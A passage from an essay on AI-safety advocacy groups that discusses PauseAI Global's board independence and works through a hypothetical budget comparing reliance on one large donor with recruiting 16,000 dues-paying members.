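Board independence is harder to judge, because a board can be independent of the donors and still defer to the founder. PauseAI Global names its three board members on its *Legal Information* page. According to the page, none of them is paid, reserves are limited to what the planned work needs, and the group will publish an annual report within six months of the end of 2025. Anyone can check these points, but the founder chairs the board. A stronger rule would require a majority of the board to have no tie to the founder, the largest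 donors or any AI company, and members' shareholdings to be on the public record.

### What would it cost to rely less on one donor?

Suppose a group spends $2 million a year. One donor gives $1.6 million, or 80%, and smaller gifts supply the other $400,000. The group wants to cut the donor's share to 50% by recruiting members who pay $50 a year.

Before costs, 12,000 members paying $50 a year would bring in $600,000, and the donor could reduce its gift to $1 million. Leading the Future's advocacy arm paid roughly a dollar for each online sign-up. At that rate, if one sign-up in fifty later pays dues, recruiting each member costs $50 in adverts, and follow-up might add $10. If a quarter of members leave each year, replacing them costs an average of $15 a year per member. If serving each member costs another $10 a year, only $25 of each member's dues is left for the group's work.

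Let N be the number of members. For a 50% share, the donor has to give as much as everyone else combined, which is $400,000 + $50N. To keep $2 million for its work, the group needs

($400,000 + $50N) + $400,000 + $25N = $2,000,000,

so N is 16,000.

| | With one main donor | With 16,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Main donor's gift | $1.6 million (80%) | $1.2 million (50%) |
| Other gifts | $400,000 | $400,000 |
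| Members' dues | None | $800,000 |
| Cost of serving and replacing members | None | $400,000 |
| Left for the group's work | $2 million | $2 million |
| Left if the main donor quits | $400,000 | $800,000 |

Recruiting the first 16,000 members would cost $960,000, nearly half a year's budget, and would take 800,000 sign-ups, four times ControlAI's mailing list. The main donor would probably have to pay for this, and would get the money back through smaller gifts in about two and a half years. If recruiting cost more than $160 a member, the dues would no longer cover the costs.

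Six new donors giving $100,000 each would bring the main donor's share down to 50% far more cheaply than recruiting members would. They would protect the group against one person's change of mind, unless all seven had their wealth in AI shares, but would bring hardly any votes. Members bring votes, but 16,000 of them spread evenly would be only about 37 in each House district. The group would do better to recruit most of them in the districts of representatives whose committees write AI bills.
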